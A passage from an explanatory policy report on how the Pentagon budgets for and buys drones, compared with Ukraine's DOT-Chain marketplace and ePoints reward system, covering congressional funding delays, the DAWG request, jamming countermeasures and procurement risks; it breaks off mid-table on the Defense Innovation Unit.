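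The Army says it has applied the lessons of IVAS to a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command. It awarded contracts worth $159 million to Anduril and $195 million to Rivet, a start-up, for 18 months of prototyping. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that Anduril had made headsets available for the Army to test by August 2026, so the Army was still testing prototypes nearly eight years after the first IVAS agreement.

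### The case for a slow process

GAO considers some added process justified because major weapons are expensive and risky, and the people who build and manage them tend to be optimistic. Outside checks do catch mistakes. Army officials who did their own assessment of a new short-range air defense missile found that some of its technologies were less mature than the contractors had reported. The Navy has refused deliveries of a new radar-hunting missile until tests show that it is safe and works as expected.

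Joint review is meant to keep the services from buying systems that don't work together. Mansouri and colleagues cite the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where soldiers and Marines struggled to communicate because soldiers relied on radios and Marines mainly on internet chat. A service buying quickly for itself can easily create that kind of problem. Officials who had taken documents through the process told GAO that comments from other offices had improved the documents.

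Formal competitions also take time, but they give every bidder the same published requirements and make favoritism easier to challenge. Skipping them can leave the government dependent on whichever company started first.

The long life of a weapon makes early mistakes expensive. The military plans to fly the F-35 fighter until 2088, and operating and maintaining it will cost an estimated $1.6 trillion, according to The Cipher Brief. The Pentagon cannot do some repairs without the manufacturer because it did not secure enough of the technical data. Securing that data would have justified spending a few more months on the original contract.

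These arguments support realistic tests, finished designs and careful contracts much more strongly than they support sending a document through 56 organizations. The frigate and the headset failed after officials ordered too much before they had a finished design or a successful test. Another layer of document review would not necessarily have prevented those orders.

### How far this applies to drones

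Cheap drones are missing from the twelve-year average because they are unlikely to cost enough in total to count as a major defense acquisition program (MDAP). The Pentagon would have to buy 900,000 drones at $5,000 each before procurement costs alone made the purchase an MDAP. The uncrewed craft that GAO assessed are large and complex. The Navy began its Orca underwater drone in 2017 and received the first prototype in September 2025. An average based on ships, missiles and aircraft is therefore a poor guide to how long a small attack drone should take.

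The old requirements process is more relevant, because after 2018 the need for joint review did not depend on price. A cheap drone that had to share data on a network used by several services could still have gone before the joint boards. At the two-week pace Senator Shaheen heard about in Odesa, a drone could change about 60 times in 852 days. A service could use a faster procedure for urgent needs, which aimed to field a first version within two years, but a drone could still change about 50 times in that period.

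## How budgets and Congress set the pace of drone buying

The Pentagon can buy a small drone without most of the reviews that slow the purchase of a warship, but it still needs money from Congress. Congress provides most defense money once a year, usually late, and only for purposes it has approved in advance. As a result, a company with a good drone may wait longer for the Pentagon to get funding than it spent designing the aircraft.

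### The budget year

The federal fiscal year begins on October 1 and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so fiscal 2027 began in October 2026. Work on each budget starts more than a year earlier. The services usually finish their proposals in the summer, and the Secretary's office revises them in the fall, before the February request. Congress is then supposed to pass both defense laws before October.

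These dates often slip. The fiscal 2027 request, due on February 2, 2026, came out in April. Congress is usually later still. From fiscal 2000 to 2026, the Pentagon began 21 of 27 years under a continuing resolution or a government shutdown, according to CSIS's *Tracking FY 2027 Defense Appropriations, Reconciliation, and the Supplemental Request*. Fiscal 2027 began the same way. The last fiscal year to start with a full defense budget was 2019. In fiscal 2026, the department went through a 43-day shutdown, a continuing resolution and a second, shorter shutdown before President Trump signed the defense law on February 3, four months into the year.

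A continuing resolution bars the Pentagon from starting new programs or raising production rates, unless Congress writes an exception into the law. The limit on production rates may hurt drone buying as much as the ban on new programs does. If last year's budget paid for 1,000 drones a month and they worked well in combat, the Pentagon could not use its regular funds to order 5,000 a month until the full budget passed.

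### Three kinds of money

Most of the money that affects drones comes in three categories. The House Appropriations Committee's *Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* (2026) shows their relative size.

| Category | House bill for 2027 | What it would pay for on a drone | Usual time to commit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $221 billion | Design, prototypes, testing | Two years |
| Procurement | $248 billion | Production in quantity | Three years |
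| Operation and maintenance | $335 billion | Training flights, repairs, spare parts | One year |

A missile normally moves through these budget categories once, in order, but a cheap drone keeps returning to development. If the enemy starts jamming its radio, research money pays for the fix, procurement money for the next thousand aircraft, and operations money for the flights that teach pilots to use the new radio. A manager who has procurement money left but no research money can't simply spend it on the fix.

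Pentagon officials have tried to get around this by treating drones as permanent research. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* reported that Lieutenant General Steven Whitney, who helps plan the department's spending, said in April 2026 that the department could buy items with research money but typically not "a large lot" of any one thing. This approach suits small batches that change often but works less well for an army that wants 100,000 copies of the version that succeeds.

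### A drone that proves itself in October 2026

Suppose a small company's drone does well for the first time in a trial with troops in October 2026, and no existing program has money to buy it. Fiscal 2027 has already begun, and the Pentagon sent its request for that year six months earlier. The Pentagon can first include the drone in its fiscal 2028 request, due on February 1, 2027.

Even that would be a rush, because the services have normally handed in their proposals by October. A senior official would have to add the drone during the final revisions and take the money from something else. If nobody does, the drone has to wait for the 2029 request.

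| What happens | When money could arrive | Wait after the trial |
|---|---|---|
| In the 2028 request; Congress finishes on time | October 2027 | 12 months |
| In the 2028 request; Congress is as late as it was for 2026 | February 2028 | 16 months |
| In the 2028 request; a continuing resolution lasts all year | October 2028 or later | At least 24 months |
| Misses the 2028 request; Congress finishes 2029 on time | October 2028 | 24 months |
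| Misses the 2028 request; Congress is four months late for 2029 | February 2029 | 28 months |

The 16-month wait is more realistic than the 12-month one because Congress rarely passes spending bills on time. Full-year continuing resolutions are unusual, but the Pentagon operated under one in fiscal 2025. That law included many exceptions, and a similar one might include an exception for the drone. In every case, after the money arrives, the program office still has to sign a contract and the company has to build the aircraft.

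Congress could shorten the wait by adding the drone to the 2027 bill, which was still unfinished in early December 2026. The money might then arrive early in 2027. Lawmakers often make such changes, and both chambers' versions of the 2027 authorization bill departed from the request for certain weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Late budgets don't usually help new products, but this one would if someone in Congress knew about the drone.

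The department could also shift money that Congress gave it for something else, a step called reprogramming. Large transfers and new programs generally need the consent of the defense committees. If the committees agreed quickly, the company might have money by the spring of 2027, but that money would have to come from another program.

The fastest way to buy a new drone is through an existing program that can buy any suitable model. The purchase would not count as a new program, so the company might get an order within weeks. This makes the wording of the budget line very important. If the line covers "small attack drones", a manager can switch suppliers when a better aircraft appears. If it names one model, the better aircraft would have to start from the beginning of the table.

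### The $54.6 billion request

In April 2026 the Pentagon requested up to $54.6 billion, with few such restrictions, for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), which tests and integrates autonomous systems. That compared with $225.9 million in fiscal 2026 and was apparently the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). By comparison, the House committee's bill for the same year included $56.7 billion for 21 ships.

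Only $1 billion of the DAWG money was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on reconciliation, a procedure that can pass one-time spending by a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes. Republicans had used it in July 2025 to pass about $150 billion for defense. The 2027 request put $350 billion of the Pentagon's $1.5 trillion into a new reconciliation bill.

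The increase of more than 24,000 percent exaggerates the new activity the Pentagon planned, because the total included work that other offices had been paying for. An unnamed Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the $53.6 billion covered "all unmanned efforts across procurement, operations and maintenance, training, sustainment, and enabling capabilities." Budget documents cited by DefenseScoop cover systems for air, land and sea, and list $39.2 billion under "Drone Dominance" for buying drones and expanding American factories. That is far more than the budget of the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small attack drones with roughly $1 billion. Jules Hurst, the acting comptroller, said the services would carry out many of the programs themselves.

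A better comparison is with the $13.4 billion the Pentagon sought for autonomous systems across the department the year before, in fiscal 2026. The request was about four times that amount, although the two totals may not cover exactly the same things. The official's description also fits poorly with Whitney's. The department listed the entire sum as research money but planned to use much of it for production, training and repairs.

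### The request in Congress

Lawmakers began asking in April what would happen if reconciliation failed. When Representative Ronny Jackson, a Texas Republican, asked Hegseth that question about DAWG, Hegseth offered no backup plan. He said the department would work "hand in glove" with Congress to pass the bill, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon's Big Bet on Reconciliation Sparks Lawmaker Concerns*.

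Congress passed a second reconciliation bill in June, but it provided $70 billion for immigration enforcement and border security and nothing for defense. At a hearing that month, Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, said a third bill "may never happen," Exchange Monitor (2026) reported. The House Appropriations Committee approved its regular defense bill on June 24 by 34 votes to 27. The bill included $1 billion for DAWG, in line with the regular request, but did not replace any of the other $53.6 billion.

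In July the House passed a budget resolution, the first step toward a third reconciliation bill. The resolution allowed $60 billion for all of defense, only slightly more than the Pentagon wanted from reconciliation for DAWG alone. The Senate postponed voting on its own version, which allowed the same sum, until after its August recess.

By September, officials were discussing which priorities to save. Lieutenant General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, said his greatest concern was that the group would lose momentum if it didn't "get something," according to Breaking Defense's *'Truly concerns me': DAWG director warns funding lapse could kill 'momentum'* (2026). Hurst said the department could ask appropriators to move its priorities into the regular budget, but would then have to cut other things or delay them until fiscal 2028. He expected final decisions in the new calendar year, according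 to Breaking Defense's *With reconciliation uncertain, Pentagon eyeing plan to retool FY27 priorities with Congress* (2026). The department would also consider cutting expensive conventional weapons to protect its spending on cheap drones, ExecutiveGov reported, but defenders of those weapons would resist.

Hegseth kept asking for the money, calling on October 14 for $50 billion in reconciliation funds to scale up autonomous and robotic systems (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*). He had also announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, whose start-up money was supposed to come from the same doubtful bill (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command*).

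Democrats then won the House in the November elections. They take control on January 3, 2027, and a party-line Republican bill will have almost no chance of passing after that.

The Senate Appropriations Committee released its own defense bill in November. Its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $92 billion more than the regular request for critical areas, including drones and defenses against them. The bill's overall total is almost the same as the Pentagon's, so most of that increase has to come from cuts elsewhere in the bill. The committee was willing to spend more on drones, but through the regular budget.

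As of December 3, Congress had passed neither the regular budget nor the reconciliation money. The continuing resolution was due to expire on December 11, and Senate leaders were negotiating a package that would combine another stopgap with the defense authorization act. The package might also fund replacements for munitions used in the war with Iran and limit further offensive operations there, according to Rosenberg and Rainey (2026), in *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*. Todd Harrison, a budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, put the chance of Congress approving even the $1.15 trillion regular request at "zero."

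In the meantime, the stopgap probably holds DAWG to its 2026 rate of about $19 million a month. For the full year, the group will most likely get close to the House's $1 billion, perhaps more if senators direct part of their increase to it. A budget of $1 billion would be more than four times DAWG's 2026 budget but less than 2 percent of the original request.

### One-time money and the drone factories

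The Senate appropriators object to one-time money partly because of its effect on manufacturers. A drone maker's lenders can't tell from a single large payment whether the government will still be buying in the fourth year. The committee argues that using one-time funds for long-term purchases undercuts the "stable signals" that encourage private investment. Its main example is the Pentagon's request for $43.4 billion in one-time spending on multiyear munitions contracts, which it calls "at best, a contradiction in terms."

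It also says that reconciliation money has moved slowly. Almost a year after the 2025 law passed, the department had obligated (committed to contracts or other spending) only 50 percent of the defense funds. The money lasts until 2029, so some delay would be reasonable, but the Pentagon had planned to spend more than $150 billion of it during fiscal 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Details Plan To Increase Reconciliation Spending To Over $150 Billion*. With about three months of the fiscal year left, it was well behind that plan. The 50 percent figure also covers ships, missile defense and much else, so it does not show that the drone programs in particular were slow.

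Hegseth uses the same argument about signals to defend the opposite policy. In the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, he called the Drone Dominance Program, which the 2025 reconciliation law funds, "a stable demand signal," meaning a published plan to buy large numbers of drones on a regular schedule. Money that Congress has already approved for several years may indeed be steadier than money that depends on annual votes, which usually come late. The Pentagon also planned to spread the DAWG money over up to five years, with the heaviest spending first and smaller orders later to keep production lines open.

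That plan could reassure a manufacturer only if the money came. A drone maker that relied on the April request would have expected a customer with $54.6 billion to spend, but by December it would have expected one with about $1 billion. It could have borrowed more safely against a smaller sum in the regular budget.

### Flexible funds and congressional control

Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026) reports three reasons Hurst gave for using reconciliation: it gives the department more time to commit the money, lets it pay for a one-time increase, and lets it respond when technology is "changing quickly." The last reason is the strongest for drones. Officials base a budget request on what they think they will need a year or more later, but Whitney said that drones now change in weeks. If the Pentagon has to name each model in advance,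 it will often request one that is already out of date.

The extra time is a less convincing reason for using reconciliation. Seamus Daniels, a budget analyst at CSIS, pointed out that the department had planned to spend all of its 2025 reconciliation money in a single year, which suggests it was not making full use of the longer deadline. There was also a political reason, since White House budget documents said reconciliation would avoid matching increases for nondefense programs, which Democrats usually demand in return for their votes.

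Members of both parties objected to losing control. Ken Calvert, the Republican who chairs the House defense appropriations subcommittee, said programs this critical deserved "full scrutiny" through the annual process. Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, compared the request to a temporary war fund that Congress created in 2001 and kept until 2021. He said the plan would shift control of a quarter of the defense budget from the committees to the White House.

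The committees' control is detailed. For example, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Department of Defense Appropriations Act, 2026* tells the department that instructions in the committees' reports "should be complied with" even though they are not in the text of the law. This control can be slow and intrusive, and lawmakers sometimes use it to protect factories in their districts. But it also gives someone outside the program a chance to stop a bad purchase, such as the Army's early orders for IVAS headsets. A $54.6 billion fund would have allowed much larger mistakes.

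Outsiders would have struggled to notice them. CSIS found that public budget documents gave limited information about what the reconciliation money for the Secretary's office would pay for, and Marks said in September that all of DAWG's systems were classified. Some lawmakers can see classified budgets, but the press, most companies and independent analysts cannot.

The two sides mainly disagree about who should be able to change a purchase, and when. Congress could put a large sum for small drones in the regular budget every year, let the department choose the models, and require it to report prices, test results and deliveries. Manufacturers would then see a regular budget line, and program managers could replace an outdated drone without a new request. The money would still be subject to continuing resolutions, so orders could not grow in the first months of most fiscal years unless Congress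 made an exception.

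## How Ukraine buys, tests and improves drones

Ukrainian combat units can order a new drone without waiting for a budget line that names it, because the government sets money aside for drones in general. Units choose from an online marketplace that opened in July 2025, when Ukraine already had hundreds of drone makers competing for orders. Products that are in stock arrive in eight or nine days on average, but only about a fifth of the drones that the country's main procurement agency buys go through the marketplace.

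### From volunteer workshops to mass production

Ukraine's drone units were badly short of money early in the full-scale invasion. Volunteers raised funds from the public to equip them, and people began assembling drones in home workshops, according to *Game of drones*, a commentary from the Polish research institute OSW. The scattered workshops were hard for Russia to bomb and could build what a particular unit wanted. Companies then entered the field, with 41 new ones registering in the aircraft industry in 2022 and 183 in 2024. By 2024 the government was buying most of the output, and that year it signed contracts for 1.6 million drones, worth about $2.7 billion.

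Reports often mix up what Ukraine has built, what it could build and what it plans to build.

| Year | Number of drones | What the number means |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 800,000 | Output, all types |
| 2024 | 2.2 million | Output, all types |
| 2025 | At least 4 million | Output, all types |
| 2026 | 7 million | Government plan, all types |
| 2026 | More than 8 million | Yearly capacity, FPV drones only |
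| 2026 | 8–9 million | One soldier's estimate of output, FPV drones only |

The output figures and the plan come from Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine will build 7 million drones in 2026*, and the capacity figure comes from the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026). Capacity for FPV drones alone exceeds the plan for all types because factories build only the drones that someone pays for. Yehor Firsov, a soldier and former member of parliament, gave the last estimate in RBC-Ukraine's *Цьогоріч в Україні виробили 8-9 мільйонів FPV-дронів* (2026). His estimate is so close to the official capacity figure that he may have been describing what the factories could make rather than what they made.

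In October 2026 the defense ministry said its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 and had signed contracts for 5.5 times as many. The headline of Powers (2026), *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, describes this as a jump in production, but the ministry was counting deliveries to one buyer. Also, 3.7 times as many is an increase of 270 percent, not 370.

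Even this growth has not met demand. OSW estimated in 2025 that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500. In November 2026 Ukraine was planning to double its drone supplies again, according to *Ukraine plans to double drone supplies, triple deep strikes* (Livingstone, 2026).

### How a filmed strike becomes an order

Units shop on two connected websites. Brave1 Market belongs to Brave1, the government's defense technology agency, and lists products that units can buy with ePoints, the credits they earn for verified strikes and missions. DOT-Chain Defence belongs to the Defence Procurement Agency and handles orders, delivery and payment. Units can also use DOT-Chain to spend a budget that the defense ministry gives them. An order paid for with ePoints goes through these steps, which Ukraine's Ministry of Defence sets out in *How the military can obtain equipment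 through DOT-Chain Defence*:

1. A crew films a strike, and the unit uploads the video to Delta, the military's battlefield information system.
2. Specialists check the footage. Delta holds the record, but people at Brave1 do the verifying.
3. If they accept the claim, points appear in the unit's Brave1 Market account.
4. An authorized member of the unit picks a product and names the district where it should go. The unit and the manufacturer agree on the exact place privately.
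5. The order moves to DOT-Chain Defence, the manufacturer delivers, and the unit signs for the goods.
6. The supplier, the unit's commander and the procurement agency sign an acceptance certificate, and the agency pays.

A claim needs at least two supporting videos, according to The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026). In one April 2026 case, the attack drone filmed its approach to a Russian soldier, and a surveillance drone then filmed his body.

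The government keeps the full list of point values secret, but officials and reporters have disclosed some. In May 2026 a unit earned 12 points for killing a Russian infantryman and 8 for wounding one, NDTV reported, citing The Times of London. The Post reported that an enemy drone pilot was worth twice as much as an infantryman, which would be 24 points. Units also earn points for reconnaissance, deliveries and evacuating the wounded.

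The point values change with the war. The reward for killing an infantryman rose from two points to six, and officials doubled it in the fall of 2025 because Russia had pulled its vehicles back and was sending small groups of men forward on foot. In early December 2026 the ministry added points for shooting down two new jet-powered Russian drones, the Geran-4 and Geran-5 (Kostenko, 2026, *За збиття реактивних "Шахедів" військовим нараховуватимуть єБали*).

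Two published figures make it possible to work out what an order costs. Ukraine's National Guard had collected more than 1.7 million points by November 2026, worth $195 million, according to Ukrinform's *Нацгвардія накопичила на Brave1 Market понад 1,7 мільйона балів за бойові результати* (2026). One point is therefore worth about $115. The first 12 brigades on DOT-Chain ordered almost 7,000 drones for 245 million hryvnias, UNN reported in *A thousand drones have already been delivered to the Ukrainian military*, or about $840 each. A unit that wanted 100 such drones would need:

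- Price: 100 × $840 = $84,000
- Points: $84,000 ÷ $115 = about 730
- Strikes: 730 ÷ 12 = about 61 infantrymen killed, or 30 drone pilots

Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* gives a price of $300 to $400 for an FPV drone, which would cut the bill by more than half. That price is probably for the simplest radio-controlled models.

Manufacturers join by signing a framework agreement that fixes the model, its specifications, its price and a maximum quantity, such as 10,000 drones over six months. The agency says this takes less than a week, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Less corruption, more competition*. The agreement does not guarantee sales. At first the agency paid only after delivery, so companies had to finance their own stock. In 2026 the ministry introduced advance payments for makers of effective drones.

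The Ministry of Defence reported in *95% of drones procured for the Defence Forces are Ukrainian-made* (2026) that items in stock took an average of nine days to deliver in May 2026. By November, the average was eight days. Products that the manufacturer still has to build take about six weeks. Some orders have arrived within 24 hours. These times start when a unit places an order, so they exclude the time needed to notice a problem and design a better drone.

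### How much goes through the marketplace

DOT-Chain Defence grew from 12 brigades in July 2025 to more than 500 units. By November 2026 it had delivered more than 1.5 million drones and other items worth over 100 billion hryvnias (roughly $2.2 billion), according to h.ua's *DOT-Chain Defence* (2026). In 2025 it supplied 7 percent of Ukraine's FPV drones. By the fall of 2026, the procurement agency was buying one in five of its drones through it.

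In 2025 a deputy minister said 70 percent of drone purchases would go through the platform in 2026 (Ukrinform, *Drones for Armed Forces to be purchased through DOT Chain Defence*), but central buying is still far larger (Kryzhanivska 2026, *Drone Marketplace*). Some of that central buying is deliberate. The ministry kept long-range strike drones off the platform because they need closer oversight and large advance payments.

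The marketplace also affects central purchases. The General Staff used to ask for particular models, often by brand. It now lists technical requirements, and the agency buys products according to a ranking based on combat data and marketplace orders. A drone that performs well for a few units can therefore win a large central order, which helps it cross the "valley of death" between prototype and large-scale purchase, where many American prototypes fail.

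That link may be weakening. In October 2026 the ministry was moving purchases to tenders decided mainly on lowest price, according to LB.ua's *Раніше це був закритий клуб* (2026). Tenders could save a lot of money on nearly identical drones. But a radio that Russia can already jam isn't worth buying at any price, so the results depend heavily on how strictly the tenders specify performance.

### Jamming and the redesigns it forces

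How fast the two armies redesign their drones depends on the kind of change.

| Ukrainian technique | Main countermeasure | Reported pace of change |
|---|---|---|
| Radio control on new frequencies | Jammers that cover more frequencies | Weeks |
| Fiber-optic control | Nets, gunfire, cutting the cable | About nine months for Ukraine to follow Russia |
| Automatic terminal guidance | Smoke, camouflage, extra armor | No reliable figure |
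| Interceptor drones | Faster, jet-powered attack drones | Months |

According to estimates cited by OSW, jamming stopped up to 75 percent of the drones both sides used in 2024. Russia has thousands of jammers along the front. The simplest response is to move the drone's radio to a frequency the local jammers don't cover, which works until Russia adjusts them. In *Military Units Receive Drones via DOT-Chain Defence in Record Time* (2025), the procurement agency gave these frequency changes as the reason for fast delivery, since a drone tuned to the wrong frequency is useless when it arrives.

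Engineers work alongside combat units and send back modified drones within weeks, according to Just Security. Some brigades rework up to half the drones they receive before flying them. This shows that soldiers can adapt quickly, but also that many drones arrive not ready for use.

Fiber-optic drones avoid jamming altogether because commands and clear video travel through a thin glass cable that the drone unwinds as it flies. The connection also works behind hills and inside buildings. But these drones cost more, maneuver less well and carry a smaller charge.

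Ukraine had fiber-optic drone models in 2023 but dropped them to concentrate on AI guidance. Russia first used its own fiber-optic drones in the summer of 2024, and from early 2025 these drones helped push Ukrainian troops out of Russia's Kursk region. Ukrainian units received their first deliveries in April 2025. A competitive market and daily contact with soldiers did not prevent this mistake, and correcting it took far longer than changing a drone's frequency.

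Euromaidan Press reported that by late 2025, fiber-optic models made up 30 to 50 percent of FPV drones in some Russian units but only about 15 percent on the Ukrainian side. The Ministry of Defence's *First 100,000 FPV drones delivered to Ukrainian military through the DOT-Chain Defence* reports that nearly a third of those drones were fiber-optic. Units that could choose their drones apparently wanted more fiber-optic models than the central system was supplying.

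Automatic terminal guidance also protects a drone from jamming, but only over the last few hundred meters. In 2025 OSW found that the video was often too poor for the software to follow a target, and that the software could not reliably steer toward a weak spot on a tank. The technology has probably improved since. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, lists greater autonomy among the reasons for Ukraine's recent success (Horowitz, *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*).

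Ukraine uses interceptor drones to defend against attack drones. Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in 2025, far too many to shoot down with Patriot missiles, which cost over $3 million each. A Ukrainian Sting interceptor costs about $2,500. By early 2026 Ukrainian companies were making up to 1,000 interceptors a day, and in February interceptors accounted for 70 percent of the Shaheds brought down in the Kyiv region, according to Just Security.

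Russia responded with jet-powered drones, which are harder to intercept because they fly faster than the older propeller-driven models. Ukraine's prime minister said Russia could launch 6,500 of them in November 2026 alone (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*). In May, Ukraine's top commander, General Oleksandr Syrsky, had mentioned Russia's growing use of these drones. The December change to ePoints therefore came months after the threat appeared, although the older rules may already have covered some of them.

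### Sea drones in the Black Sea

Ukraine had almost no navy left when it began attacking Russian warships with uncrewed boats at Sevastopol in October 2022. The boats are small, sit low in the water and carry explosives in the bow. A pilot steers them by satellite link from hundreds of kilometers away. In February and March 2024, groups of Magura boats sank a missile corvette, a landing ship and a patrol ship. When several boats attack together, the later ones can aim at the hole the first one made.

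Russia put barriers across harbor entrances and hunted Ukraine's sea drones with helicopters. Ukraine then mounted anti-aircraft missiles on some of the drones. It said that one of these drones shot down a Russian helicopter on December 31, 2024, and that others destroyed two fighter jets in May 2025. Ukraine took about two years to go from the first exploding boats to ones that could defend themselves, so sea drones have changed much more slowly than FPV drones.

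The boats helped push Russia to move most of its larger ships east from Sevastopol to Novorossiysk, and made it easier for Ukraine to keep a grain shipping route open. Missiles also contributed, sinking the fleet's flagship, the Moskva, in April 2022 and later hitting its headquarters. Horowitz also counts the Black Sea among Ukraine's main successes with new technology.

The defense ministry claims that drones destroyed or disabled 1,039 Russian boats in 2026. According to h.ua's *Безпілотники України уразили понад 2 млн цілей у 2026 році* (2026), that figure counts hits by aerial drones, and the category covers launches and small boats.

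### How effective the drones are

In January 2026 the National Security and Defense Council attributed 60 percent of Russia's losses to FPV drones. It did not explain how it counted losses or whether they meant people, equipment or both. Outside figures, including RUSI's estimate for equipment, are similar. OSW cites estimates that drones of all types cause 70 to 80 percent of Russian casualties. These figures measure different things, and outside analysts often have to rely on Ukrainian officers and footage. Still, the figures make it very likely that drones cause most of Russia's losses at the front.

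Individual drones fail much more often than that share suggests. OSW reports that 60 to 80 percent of FPV strikes do not destroy their target, mainly because of jamming and armor. At that rate, Ukraine needs 2.5 to 5 drones for each target it destroys. FPV drones have been so effective because Ukraine can afford to lose many of them. At $840 per drone, each destroyed target takes $2,100 to $4,200 worth of drones, which is a low price for destroying a truck or an armored vehicle.

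The ministry's own totals are roughly consistent with this. It counted more than 2 million verified drone hits in the first eleven months of 2026, not all of them complete, according to Ukrinform's *Сили оборони цьогоріч уразили дронами понад 2 мільйони ворожих цілей* (2026). If Ukraine used drones as fast as it planned to produce them, at 7 million a year, it used about three per hit. The real ratio could be quite different because crews reuse some drones and hold others in stock. A verified hit also does not always destroy the target.

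The count of hits also has problems. October's total was almost two and a half times January's, but Ukraine had more drones by then, and winter weather makes flying harder. Units earn equipment for the hits they report, and the agency that checks the videos also runs the program. Requiring two videos makes the count more credible than most wartime claims, though the Post could not independently verify the footage it saw. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish team of military analysts, told the Post that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the dead from the wounded or show how many wounded return to fight.

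Drones have given neither side a lasting lead. In December 2025, Kirichenko argued that *Russia has learned from Ukraine and is now winning the drone war* (Kirichenko, 2025). By the following spring, Ukraine had halted Russian advances in several places, and Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment described the two sides' drone forces as roughly equal at the front. He also said that "just killing Russian infantry" would not win the war. Ukraine has since put more effort into striking supply routes and other targets behind the front.

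### Chinese parts

The ministry says 95 percent of the drones its agency buys are made in Ukraine, a figure that refers to where they are assembled. But almost 89 percent of Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese components, according to Just Security, and about 90 percent of the optical fiber on the market comes from China.

Ukraine's dependence on foreign drone parts varies by component. Ukrainian companies meet 70 percent of the demand for control radios and 55 percent for analog video transmitters. They make only 25 percent of the flight controllers in Ukrainian FPV drones and 14 percent of the motors and thermal cameras, Euromaidan Press reported in late 2025. The marketplace does little to reduce this dependence, because companies compete on price, quality and delivery speed, and Chinese parts help keep prices down. American drone programs restrict Chinese parts.

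China could cut off supplies, but OSW considers a complete cutoff unlikely. Many Chinese goods reach Ukraine through other countries, especially Poland, so a ban on sales to Ukraine alone would have limited effect. To cut Ukraine off completely, China would have to stop exporting to all of those countries too.

### Quality, favoritism and corruption

The Unmanned Systems Forces, the Ukrainian military's separate drone branch, fly more than 250 models. This variety helps engineers test ideas, but it makes training, repairs and quality control harder. In December 2024 the government began requiring suppliers to certify their drones. According to OSW, the rule slowed deliveries and created new opportunities for corruption, because a company could not sell without the right documents.

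Secrecy adds to the risk. In 2024 the government bought only about 14 percent of its drones by value through open tenders and the rest under classified procedures. Ukraine's corruption prevention agency (NACP) says in *Ministry of Defense implements new approach to UAV procurement* that requests naming particular products created conditions for abuse. An official could favor a supplier by writing its model into the request. Letting units choose reduces that risk because it is harder to bribe 500 units than one office.

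The marketplace also has a milder bias, in that units tend to order from manufacturers they already know, even when a less familiar product is just as good. On Valentine's Day 2026, the agency launched the "Cupidrones" campaign to match units with lesser-known makers. Reviews could help too, but when Ukrainska Pravda looked at the site, only procurement officers could write them, not the soldiers who flew the drones.

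Adding a new model or changing a price also took extra agreements and paperwork. This is a more serious flaw than slow delivery in a system meant to keep up with changes at the front, because an engineer may fix a drone in two weeks and then have to wait for permission to sell the new version.

### What the points reward

ePoints let commanders change what thousands of crews aim at without issuing a new order to each of them. Mykhailo Fedorov, a minister who championed the program, said that raising the reward for killing infantry from two points to six doubled the number killed in a month, according to Euromaidan Press' *Politico*, a summary of a Politico report. He offered no comparison that would rule out other causes, such as heavier Russian attacks.

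Crews may go after points when something else matters more. Early on, they could score easily by hitting whatever was in front of them. Officials have since raised rewards for harder targets, including trucks and barracks far behind the front. In *Ukraine 'E-Points' System Steers Units Toward More Strategic Targets* (2026), Kateryna Stepanenko of the Institute for the Study of War and a Ukrainian analyst who used to fly drones told Business Insider that the change was working. The system is still poorly suited to useful work that is hard to film, such as deterring Russian trucks from using a road.

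Points also help the strongest units most, because a unit that scores well can buy more drones and score again. The ministry limits this effect by treating the marketplace as an addition to central supply, so a unit with few points still receives drones. In 2025, Fedorov admitted that units were earning points faster than Ukraine could deliver the drones they had bought.

The difference between 8 points for a wounded soldier and 12 for a dead one is more troubling. It gives a crew a reason to strike a wounded man again, which the laws of war forbid once he can no longer fight. The strength of that incentive depends largely on whether the people who check the videos reject such cases. Canada modeled its drone marketplace on Ukraine's in 2026 but left out the points.

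### Russia's mass production

Russia planned to build 7.3 million FPV drones and 7.8 million warheads for various types of drone in 2026, according to the Ukrainian general Syrsky in Kyiv Post's *Russia Plans 7.3 Million FPV Drones in 2026, Syrsky Warns*. The exact figures are uncertain because he was describing an enemy's plan. If they are about right, Ukraine's output no longer gives it much of a numerical advantage.

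Russia relies more on large state companies with long contracts. Just Security argues that this helps them mass-produce proven designs but makes them slow to adapt. Fiber-optic drones are an important exception, because Russia was the first to use them at the front in large numbers, while Ukraine was still testing its own.

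## Faster buying routes: the Defense Innovation Unit, Replicator and the 2025 reforms

The Pentagon had faster ways to buy technology well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) has been signing prototype deals with commercial companies since 2016, typically taking about six months to reach each one. In 2023 the department launched Replicator, which tried to use DIU's methods to field thousands of drones within two years, but troops had received only hundreds by the deadline.

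### How DIU buys a prototype

DIU starts with a problem brought by a military customer, such as detecting when someone is interfering with GPS signals. It publishes a short problem statement instead of a list of specifications. Companies reply with a paper of about five pages or a deck of about 15 slides. GAO's *Defense Innovation Unit* (2025) describes the steps and the time DIU allows for each.

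| Stage | What happens | Planned time |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | DIU checks that companies already sell something that might help | None set |
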